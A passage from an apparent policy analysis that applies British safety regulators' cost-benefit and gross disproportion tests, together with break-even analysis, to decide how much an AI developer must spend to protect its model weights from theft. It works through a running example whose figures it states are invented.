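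This division of labor makes sense because a chemical company can estimate how many people an explosion would kill, but has little basis for valuing a loss of trust in government. If HSE asked every company to make that judgment, two identical plants might face different requirements because their managers had different political views.

The same division would leave most of the running example unchanged for a developer deciding how to protect its weights. The deaths from misuse and from a faster race are societal risk, so the developer would count all $14 billion. Whoever writes the security rules would account for damaged alliances, exposed state secrets and lost faith in the government. If the government required SL4 partly to protect its secrets, the developer should not count those secrets again when it considers going beyond SL4. But if nobody had written a rule, the secrets would be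 missing from both decisions.

HSE gives extra weight to large accidents because it holds that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each. The British survey by Jones-Lee and Loomes found little sign of that aversion, so the extra weight may reflect the political reaction more than what individuals say they would pay.

HSE also sets a limit on societal risk that does not depend on cost. It proposes to treat the risk from a single major industrial activity as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills at least 50 people is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit becomes stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, so for 500 people it is 1 in 50,000. HSE regards risks below a hundredth of the limit as broadly acceptable, and between those two levels the company must apply the gross disproportion test. HSE based the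 limit on the risk that ministers judged just tolerable at the industrial sites on Canvey Island, on the Thames.

In the running example, that limit gives a very different answer from the cost comparison. The yearly chance of theft is 3%, and a theft has a 0.0075% chance of leading to an event that kills one million people, so the risk of such an event is about 1 in 440,000 a year. Extending HSE's line to one million deaths would put the limit at 1 in 100 million a year, so the risk would be about 225 times too high. It would still be 75 times too high after the developer bought the $200 million measure. In the cost comparison, the same misuse risk was too small to make the measure compulsory at its full cost, even at a disproportion factor of 10.

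Those multiples are not a finding about AI. HSE states that the limits apply directly only to major industrial installations, and extrapolating from 50 deaths to one million assumes that public tolerance keeps falling at the same rate. The calculation does show that governments have to decide whether some risks are intolerable at any price. If they decide that some are, a developer cannot use a cost comparison to determine when it has done enough.

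### For and against the security framing

Officials who treat weight theft as a national security issue can consider harms that a money total would miss. In the cryptography case, an analyst who added up only fraud and replacement costs would leave out the main reason a government would worry. Officials can also act on evidence they cannot publish. An attacker might use a detailed public estimate of the harm from a cryptographic weakness to choose which systems to try first.

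Secret findings can still be checked. Britain's cybersecurity agency examined the cryptographic discovery without publishing it, and a second agency's confirmation is better evidence than the companies' word alone. A government could likewise show a secret estimate of harm to reviewers with security clearance who did not work on the policy. It could also publish the cost of a measure while keeping the benefit secret, since attackers can rarely learn much from the cost.

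The main objection is that an unmeasured benefit can justify any cost. If officials call the harm from a single leak "extreme" without estimating it, they can use the same argument for a $200 million measure and a $20 billion one. BIS limited the burden by making exceptions for allies and open-weight models, but its published reasoning doesn't show how high a cost it would have accepted. The benefit of keeping weights from a rival also depends on whether the rival could get the same ability by distillation or from an open-weight model, and officials can leave that question unanswered if they present the benefit as self-evident.

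Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a different objection, that talk of an arms race can weaken safety standards, though they write about military use of AI rather than theft. They argue that societies should decide democratically how much risk to accept from a technology, and that engineers should then show that a system stays within that limit. Instead, they say, AI companies and some safety organizations have used the race with China and speculative existential risks to justify setting looser limits themselves, and corporate secrecy and military classification make this harder for outsiders to notice.

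Khlaaf and West draw their historical evidence from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis who worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr wanted scientists to estimate the risks and the public's representatives to decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He did this work during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, and Khlaaf and West conclude that rivalry with another power is no excuse for abandoning explicit limits.

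Part of their case is now weaker. They described many claims about AI's capabilities as speculative, but models have since completed simulated attacks on corporate networks and found new weaknesses in cryptography. Their argument about who should set the limits does not depend on how capable the models are, and it is also plausible outside the military. A government that fears losing a race might demand strong security for the weights while excusing the developer from testing the model properly, and both decisions would count as protecting national security.

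The national security framing more often raises standards for protection against theft, because a government that fears a rival wants to keep that rival out. The danger that Khlaaf and West describe is greater when officials use the framing to decide how quickly a company may build or deploy a model. A regulator could limit that danger by requiring security measures in addition to safety testing, so that a developer could not substitute one for the other.

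On balance, the national security framing justifies adding harms to the analysis but not skipping it. Officials may have legitimate reasons to withhold a monetary estimate of the harm averted, but they can still explain publicly which thieves a measure would stop, what those thieves could do without the stolen weights, and how much the measure costs.

### The price implied by SL4 or SL5

A government could avoid publishing any value for H by requiring developers to meet a fixed standard, such as SL4 or SL5 on RAND's scale. It would still be putting a minimum price on the harm, if it believed that the benefit justified the cost:

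DF × H ≥ yearly cost ÷ reduction in the yearly chance of theft

Suppose the $200 million measure in the running example takes the developer from SL3 to SL4, and that going on to SL5 would cost another $800 million a year and halve the remaining chance of theft. The new figures are also invented, and the table leaves out the developer's own savings.

| Step | Extra cost per year | Yearly chance of theft | Implied minimum for DF × H |
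|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 to SL4 | $200 million | from 3% to 1% | $10 billion |
| SL4 to SL5 | $800 million | from 1% to 0.5% | $160 billion |

At a disproportion factor of 1, the $14 billion of harm in the running example justifies the first step but not the second. A government that accepted that estimate would need a factor of more than 11 to justify the second step, slightly above the highest of HSE's rules of thumb. To justify it with a factor of 10, the government would have to believe that harms outside the estimate, such as exposed secrets, added at least $2 billion per theft, or at least $146 billion with a factor of 1.

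Officials should do this calculation for each step separately. The whole move from SL3 to SL5 costs $1 billion and cuts the risk of theft by 2.5 percentage points, which works out to $40 billion per theft prevented. That average hides how much more it costs to prevent each theft in the second step. The two steps also stop different thieves, so the $160 billion figure applies to theft by one of the most capable states, not by a ransomware gang.

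A uniform standard implies different dollar values for the harm from a theft at different companies. If a second developer attracted fewer attackers, the same $200 million might lower its yearly chance of theft by only half a percentage point, and requiring SL4 would imply that a theft would cause $40 billion in harm. That could be reasonable if its model were four times as dangerous as the first developer's, but it is hard to defend if the model is less capable. A graded standard would reduce the problem by tying the required security level to what the model can do and how much a thief would want it.

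The implied price can also change without anyone reassessing the harm. If a shortage of specialized hardware doubled the cost of SL5, the minimum in the table would rise to $320 billion. If the cost kept rising, the developer would eventually be excused from SL5 under the gross disproportion test, but not under a fixed standard unless the regulator had included an exception for cost.

Nobody can work out these prices from the security level alone, because RAND defines its levels by the type of attacker, not the chance of theft. Two developers could both meet SL4 and still face different chances of theft. A government would have to estimate those chances before it could work out the price its standard implies. By contrast, Khlaaf and West describe a scale from safety engineering, the Safety Integrity Levels, that gives each level a failure rate. At the highest level, a safety system may fail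 between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the times it is needed.

If a government required SL4 but not SL5, an analyst might infer that it valued the harm, multiplied by its disproportion factor, at between $10 billion and $160 billion. The upper limit is less reliable than the lower one, since officials might leave out SL5 only because they doubt that any company could reach it soon.

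## Running the test when the harm is uncertain

A government that sets a fixed standard puts an unstated price on the harm. An analyst can do the same arithmetic before the decision. They work out how large H would have to be for the measure to justify its cost, then judge whether H is at least that large. This is break-even analysis. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024) describes it as asking how high the benefits would have to be to justify a regulation. For a security measure:

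break-even H = net yearly cost ÷ (DF × Δp)

Experts may never agree on H within a factor of 100, but they can often agree on whether it exceeds a given threshold. If the threshold is $8 billion, an expert who puts H at $20 billion and another who puts it at $2 trillion would both require the measure. If a third expert puts H at $1 billion, all three at least know that the disagreement that matters is whether H exceeds $8 billion.

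H is an average over the possible outcomes of a theft, so it can be very different from the most likely outcome. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a theft would do $1 billion of harm and a 10% chance that it would do $100 billion. H is then $10.9 billion, which is above the $8 billion line, even though the harm would probably be far below it. An analyst who asked a panel whether a theft would "probably" do more than $8 billion of harm would be told no, and could wrongly conclude that H is below the line.

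### The land-border rule

The American rule on travel documents at land borders, mentioned earlier for its estimates of deaths from terrorism, was an early test of the method. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, had no reliable way to estimate how much terrorism the rule would prevent. They calculated how much it would have to prevent:

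critical risk reduction = yearly cost of the rule ÷ yearly loss from terrorism without it

The version that the border agency preferred would cost $360 million a year. The researchers estimated the loss from terrorism with an insurance industry model that combines the probability and damage of dozens of types of attack on several thousand targets. Under the model's standard estimate of the threat, terrorism would cost the United States $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on the values used for deaths and injuries. The rule would therefore have to cut the risk by 7% to 13% to break even. When the researchers also halved and doubled the threat estimate and tried a much lower value for casualties, the range widened to between 3.5% and 35%.

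If a measure costs more than the entire expected loss, the ratio exceeds 100% and the measure can't pass however well it works. In the running example, a 3% yearly chance of theft and $0.98 billion of misuse harm give an expected loss of only $29 million a year. At a disproportion factor of 1, a measure with a net cost above that would fail even if it ended theft completely. Adding the race harm raises the expected loss to about $420 million a year. A measure with a net cost of $160 million then has to prevent 38% of that loss to pass, and the measure in the example prevents two-thirds.

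LaTourrette and Willis caution that a break-even figure shows how much a regulation needs to achieve but doesn't predict how much it will. Someone still had to judge whether checking passports could prevent a tenth of all terrorism. In the running example, by contrast, the analyst has an estimate of the measure's effect from separate modeling but doesn't know the size of the harm.

### Two recent cybersecurity rules

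DSIT's November 2025 impact assessment, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, used break-even analysis because the ministry could not estimate how many attacks the bill would prevent. The bill would extend British security rules to companies that manage other firms' computer systems, to data centers, and to "large load controllers", which remotely adjust how much electricity appliances use. Complying would cost these companies £125 million a year.

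| Companies | Number | Yearly cost | Loss per attack | Attacks the bill must prevent each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT service providers and data centers | 852 | £120 million | £1.1 million | 109 |
| Large load controllers | 11 | £5 million | £0.44 million | 11 |

The first group would break even if about one company in eight avoided an attack each year. For the second group, every company would have to avoid one every year, which seems implausible. But the £0.44 million is only the attacked company's own loss, and an attack on a load controller could also disrupt the electricity supply. DSIT cites an estimate that an attack on London's electricity distribution networks would cost £20.6 million to £111.4 million in lost GDP. At those values, the rule for load controllers would break even if it prevented one such attack every 4 to 22 years.

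DSIT also compared the £125 million cost of the rules with the £943 million that the companies would lose if each suffered one attack a year. This comparison is much less useful because it counts all the harm instead of only the part that the rules would prevent.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025), a rule for American ships and ports published that January, has no break-even figure. It requires security plans, drills and tests in which hired hackers try to break in, at a cost of about $1.2 billion over ten years, or $138.7 million a year. The Coast Guard said it could not put a money value on the benefits because it could not project how many attacks would happen without the rule, how much harm they would do, how many the rule would prevent, or what companies would have done anyway. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security, United States Coast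 Guard* (2025), a procedural review for Congress, recorded the cost and the lack of a benefit estimate without objection.

All four difficulties apply to the theft of a model, but they don't rule out a break-even figure. The Coast Guard describes a 2017 attack that cost a global shipping company nearly $300 million. The Coast Guard's rule would pay for itself if it prevented one loss of that size about every two years. Readers could compare that rate with a count the Coast Guard cites of 46 attacks that significantly affected the maritime industry worldwide from 2010 to 2020, most of which were presumably less costly.

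### Break-even figures as a case against spending

Mark Stewart and John Mueller have used the method to argue that some security spending is wasteful. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, examined three American measures meant to stop a repeat of the attacks of September 11, 2001. For each one, they calculated how likely an otherwise successful attack would have to be for the measure to justify its cost:

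- Secondary barriers, which block the way to the cockpit when its door is open, would cost $13.5 million a year. They break even if there would otherwise be one attack every 200 years.
- A program that lets pilots carry guns breaks even at a 2% yearly chance, or one attack every 50 years.
- Air marshals, at $1.2 billion a year, break even only if there would otherwise be more than two attacks a year.

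Stewart and Mueller suggested installing the barriers on every airliner, doubling the budget for armed pilots and cutting the budget for marshals by 75%. They expected this to save hundreds of millions of dollars a year with at most a negligible effect on security. They left the final judgment about the threat to the decision-maker, but even without a precise forecast, it is reasonable to doubt that the United States faces more than two such attacks a year.

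Break-even analysis is most persuasive when the break-even value of H is far outside the plausible range. Suppose a developer could spend $1 billion a year to lower the chance of theft from 1% to 0.99%. At a factor of 1, the spending would be worthwhile only if a theft did $10 trillion of harm. That figure is implausibly high, so a regulator could reject the proposal without settling any of the disputes about H.

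The method can also shift the burden of proof. In earlier work on full-body scanners, Stewart and Mueller calculated that there would have to be 1.6 to 3.3 attacks a year for someone to be 90% certain that the scanners were worth their cost. That standard requires a measure's supporters to show that it is almost certainly worth its cost. HSE puts the burden on the measure's opponents. With the same evidence about a stolen model, the two standards could easily lead to opposite decisions.

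### Assumptions inside a break-even figure

Farrow and Shapiro found that the US Department of Homeland Security's break-even analyses depended on important unstated assumptions. They wanted security regulation to move toward full benefit-cost analysis, though they expected this to be difficult. Their criticism is sound, because a break-even line can look more objective than an estimate of H while depending on just as many choices. For example, DSIT's figures for load controllers changed greatly depending on whose losses were counted.

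Omissions can raise or lower the break-even point. LaTourrette and Willis disclosed that their insurance model left out indirect economic losses, which made the rule look harder to justify than it was. They also left out any trade with Canada and Mexico that might be lost because of the border checks, which made the rule look easier to justify.

The test also assumes that attackers don't adapt to a stronger defense. Stewart and Mueller defended treating the threat as a fixed probability partly by arguing that many terrorists are unsophisticated and adapt poorly. State hackers probably adapt much better. LaTourrette and Willis warn that attackers may move to a less protected target, in which case a measure transfers the risk without reducing it. If half of the thieves who gave up on the developer in the running example copied a similar model from a competitor, the measure would lower the overall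 chance of a theft by 0.01 a year instead of 0.02, and the break-even H would double.

The break-even threshold also depends on which threats the analyst counts. Stewart and Mueller considered one type of hijacking but note that security measures often address several threats. An SL5 facility would also make it harder to steal a developer's research methods or tamper with a model during training. An analyst who charges the facility's full cost to weight theft therefore sets the threshold too high.

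### Choosing the disproportion factor

HSE's two reasons for a higher factor, greater individual risk and more severe accidents, conflict in the running example. A theft would cause an expected 1,075 deaths and has a 3% chance of happening each year, so the expected toll is about 32 deaths a year. Across eight billion people, each person's yearly risk is roughly 1 in 250 million, which favors a low factor. But the worst event in the example would kill 100 million people, which favors a high one.

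Severity seems a better guide here than average risk per person, which can be tiny even when an event threatens almost everyone, because the event is very unlikely. A factor of 10 is therefore defensible for epidemics and wars. It is harder to justify for ransomware, where most of the harm is lost money and victims can insure against some of it. An analyst could apply separate factors to these parts of H before adding them together.

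The British factors may also change. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) reported in its interim findings that many stakeholders wanted a fresh look at how regulators apply the principle behind the test. Its final report recommended that the government, instead of individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. Regulators are now working with the government on a Proportionality Action Plan, which should put new methods fully into practice by mid-2027, according to ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026).

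*A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, warns about the change. It argues that the government may shift the baseline from which regulators judge proportionality if it treats caution as inefficiency, in an industry where failure could be catastrophic.

An analyst can prepare for such a change by reporting the lowest factor that makes the measure compulsory:

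lowest factor = net yearly cost ÷ (Δp × H)

For misuse alone, the lowest factor that would require the measure is $160 million ÷ $19.5 million, or 8.2. If the government lowered the highest factor from 10 to 8, misuse alone would no longer be enough to require the measure. With the race harm included, the lowest factor is about 0.6, so the same reform would make no difference.

### The running example completed

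All of the inputs are still invented. The measure costs $160 million a year after the developer's own savings, and it lowers the yearly chance of theft by 0.02. The break-even H is therefore $8 billion at a factor of 1, about $2.7 billion at a factor of 3 and $0.8 billion at a factor of 10. HSE's figure of 3 is for risks to workers, so here it is only a middle value.

| Deaths counted | H | Compulsory at factor 1? | Compulsory at factor 3? | Compulsory at factor 10? |
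|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse only, worldwide | $0.98 billion | No | No | Yes |
| Misuse and race, worldwide | $14 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse and race, Americans only | $0.59 billion | No | No | No |

When the analyst counts only misuse, the result depends on the factor chosen. Even at a factor of 10, the measure is only narrowly compulsory, and it would stop being so if the increase in the yearly chance of a deadly event were below about 1 in 12,000 instead of the assumed 1 in 10,000. Forecasters can't distinguish between those two probabilities, so a developer that relied on this row alone could reasonably expect a challenge.

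Including harm from the race makes the measure compulsory at every factor, because the race accounts for 93% of H. The decision therefore depends on whether a theft would make a catastrophe between rival states more likely. For the measure to be compulsory at a factor of 1, the theft would have to raise the chance of an event that kills 100 million people by at least 1 in 185,000, a little over half of the assumed 1 in 100,000. At a factor of 3, an increase of 1 in 770,000 would be enough.

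If a theft might either raise the danger from the race or lower it by the same amount, then at a factor of 1 the decision-maker would have to be 77% sure that it raises the danger to justify the measure. At a factor of 3, they would have to be 57% sure. At a factor of 10, even odds are enough, because the harm from misuse alone justifies the measure.

If only American deaths count, the measure isn't compulsory at any of the three factors. But if Americans suffered 5.7% of the deaths instead of the assumed 4.2%, it would become compulsory at a factor of 10. A regulator that is allowed to count only domestic harm should therefore put more effort into estimating where the deaths would occur than into refining the price of a death.

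### When the worst case decides the result

The largest event in the example kills 100 million people, but a stolen model might conceivably contribute to something worse. Writing about climate change in 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss from a catastrophe can be infinite. People have little evidence about extreme outcomes, so the probabilities they assign to larger losses should fall only slowly. Each further loss also does more harm as a society gets closer to ruin. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected loss grows without limit as worse outcomes are included.

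Suppose a $1 billion loss has a 1% chance of happening, and each loss ten times as large is half as likely as the one before. These losses add $10 million, $50 million, $250 million and so on to the expected loss, which grows without limit. If each loss ten times as large were instead 100 times less likely, they would add $10 million, $1 million, $100,000 and so on, and the expected loss would level off at about $11 million.

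William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that Weitzman's result holds only if the probabilities of worse outcomes fall slowly enough and people place an unlimited value on avoiding ruin. People don't seem to value it that highly, since they accept small risks of death in return for modest amounts of money or convenience. A society that placed an unlimited value on its survival would have to spend nearly everything it had on any remote threat, such as a large asteroid.

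Nordhaus's objection to an infinite value of H is convincing. A calculation that counts only living people can't produce an infinite total anyway, since no event can kill more than about eight billion. At $13 million each, their deaths would come to roughly $100,000 trillion. But Weitzman's argument is still a problem for a total that large. At a factor of 1, the measure would break even if a theft raised the chance of human extinction by just 1 in 13 million. Nobody can tell whether the true increase is 1 in 13 million or 1 in 13 billion, and the decision could depend on it.

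Analysts often deal with this by capping the loss, which means counting any loss above the cap as equal to the cap. This makes the total manageable, but the choice of cap largely determines the answer. The table shows the running example under different caps, with an invented 1 in 1 million chance of extinction added.

| Most deaths counted in one event | Expected deaths per theft | H | Lowest factor that makes the measure compulsory |
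|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 86 | $1.1 billion | 7.2 |
| 100 million | 1,175 | $15.3 billion | 0.5 |
| 8 billion (no cap) | 9,075 | $118 billion | 0.07 |

Raising the cap from one million deaths to eight billion increases H about a hundredfold, with no change in the evidence. Choosing the lowest cap would remove nearly all of the harm from the estimate, even though an analyst might describe that choice as a refusal to speculate.

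LaTourrette and Willis had a milder form of this problem when they tried to base the break-even figure on a single scenario, a nuclear explosion in an American city. The border rule would have had to prevent one explosion every 100 years at their model's average loss of $42 billion, but only one every 1,400 years at the highest loss of $625 billion. They also argued that averages can mislead when the worst losses are irreversible. A measure that limits those losses may be justified even if it barely lowers the average.

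The extreme cases therefore deserve a separate decision. The analyst can end the main calculation at the largest event for which they can describe a credible path from the theft to the deaths, then state separately how likely extinction would have to be for that risk alone to justify the measure. Officials can then say openly whether they're willing to base the decision on such a small, untestable probability.

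### Errors that change the answer

Several mistakes can reverse the result of the test, and most of them leave signs that a reviewer can spot.

An analyst can count caution twice by using pessimistic inputs for H and then multiplying by a high factor. If they took 1 in 1,000 as a safe upper figure for the misuse probability and applied a factor of 10, the spending limit would be $1.95 billion a year instead of $195 million. The usual sign is inputs labelled "conservative" alongside a factor well above 1. Best estimates belong in H because the factor already supplies the caution. HSE does expect an analysis to show whether its assumptions are suitably cautious, but the analyst can show this by varying the inputs separately.

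If H is set to the company's market value, the estimate rises and falls with the share price. It is also the same whether a gang steals the weights and publishes them or a spy agency steals them and keeps them secret. For a developer worth $500 billion, the security measure would appear to be worth $10 billion a year, about 36 times its value in the running example.

A calculation that never mentions open-weight models, or that has the harm continuing for years after the theft, probably assumes the thief has no alternative. For a public leak of a model like Claude Mythos Preview, that mistake would raise the estimate of extra cybercrime from the $5.1 billion calculated earlier to about $51 billion. At a factor of 1, the measure is compulsory only with the larger figure.

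Harms without a price tend to be counted as zero in a total. DSIT's table of wider effects gives the value for national security as "N/A". The ministry explained that some of the bill's measures had a negative net value despite significant unpriced benefits, but a reader who copied only the totals would conclude that those measures did more harm than good. If the analyst in the running example had priced only misuse, the missing harms would have to be about $7 billion per theft to change the decision at a factor of 1.

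Valuing measures one at a time understates their benefit when they work only as a set. Suppose two controls cost $80 million a year each and close two different routes to the weights. If the developer installs only one, most thieves take the other route, and the yearly chance of theft falls from 3% to 2.9%. With H at $14 billion, each control alone is worth $14 million a year and fails the test at a factor of 1 or 3. Together they lower the chance to 1% and are worth $280 million a year, more than their combined cost of $160 million. A reviewer should be suspicious if a developer has rejected every item on a list without testing any combination.

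The opposite mistake is to count the same protection more than once. Stewart and Mueller modeled aviation security as a series of layers, any of which might stop an attack, so each layer adds protection only against attacks the others would miss. If two independent controls would each halve a 3% chance of theft, together they reduce it to 0.75%. Adding their separate reductions would suggest that they eliminate theft. The safest approach is to value the whole set first, then remove each control in turn and see how much protection is lost.

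### What to report

A reader should be able to replace any disputed input and work out the new result without asking the analyst for help. The report should therefore contain:

- The measure's yearly cost before and after the developer's own savings, and the kinds of thief it would stop.
- The reduction in the chance of theft, who estimated it, and how far it allows for thieves who would turn to another developer.
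- Each part of H on a separate line, with the assumed head start, the probability, the number of deaths and the price per death. Each line needs a range, and the range for the race should extend below zero.
- Whose losses H includes, and the result under at least one other choice.
- The break-even H at each factor, the factor that the analyst recommends and why, and the lowest factor that makes the measure compulsory.
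- The harms that have no price, in their own units where possible, and how large they would have to be to reverse the decision.
- The largest event in the calculation, and the chance of a worse one that would justify the measure by itself.
- The existing good practice that applies, since HSE does not accept a cost comparison as the only argument.

The conclusion should state the judgment that decides the result in terms that people outside economics can assess. For the running example, it might read, "At a factor of 1, the developer must adopt this measure if a theft would raise the chance of a war or accident that kills 100 million people by at least 1 in 185,000." A minister or judge can ask experts about that statement much more easily than about a bare total of $14 billion.

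The report also needs a date and a list of events that would require a new calculation, such as the release of a much stronger open-weight model. If the head start in the running example shrank from nine months to three, the harm from misuse would fall from $975 million to $325 million. The lowest factor for misuse alone would then rise from 8.2 to about 25, so a measure that was compulsory at a factor of 10 would no longer be compulsory.
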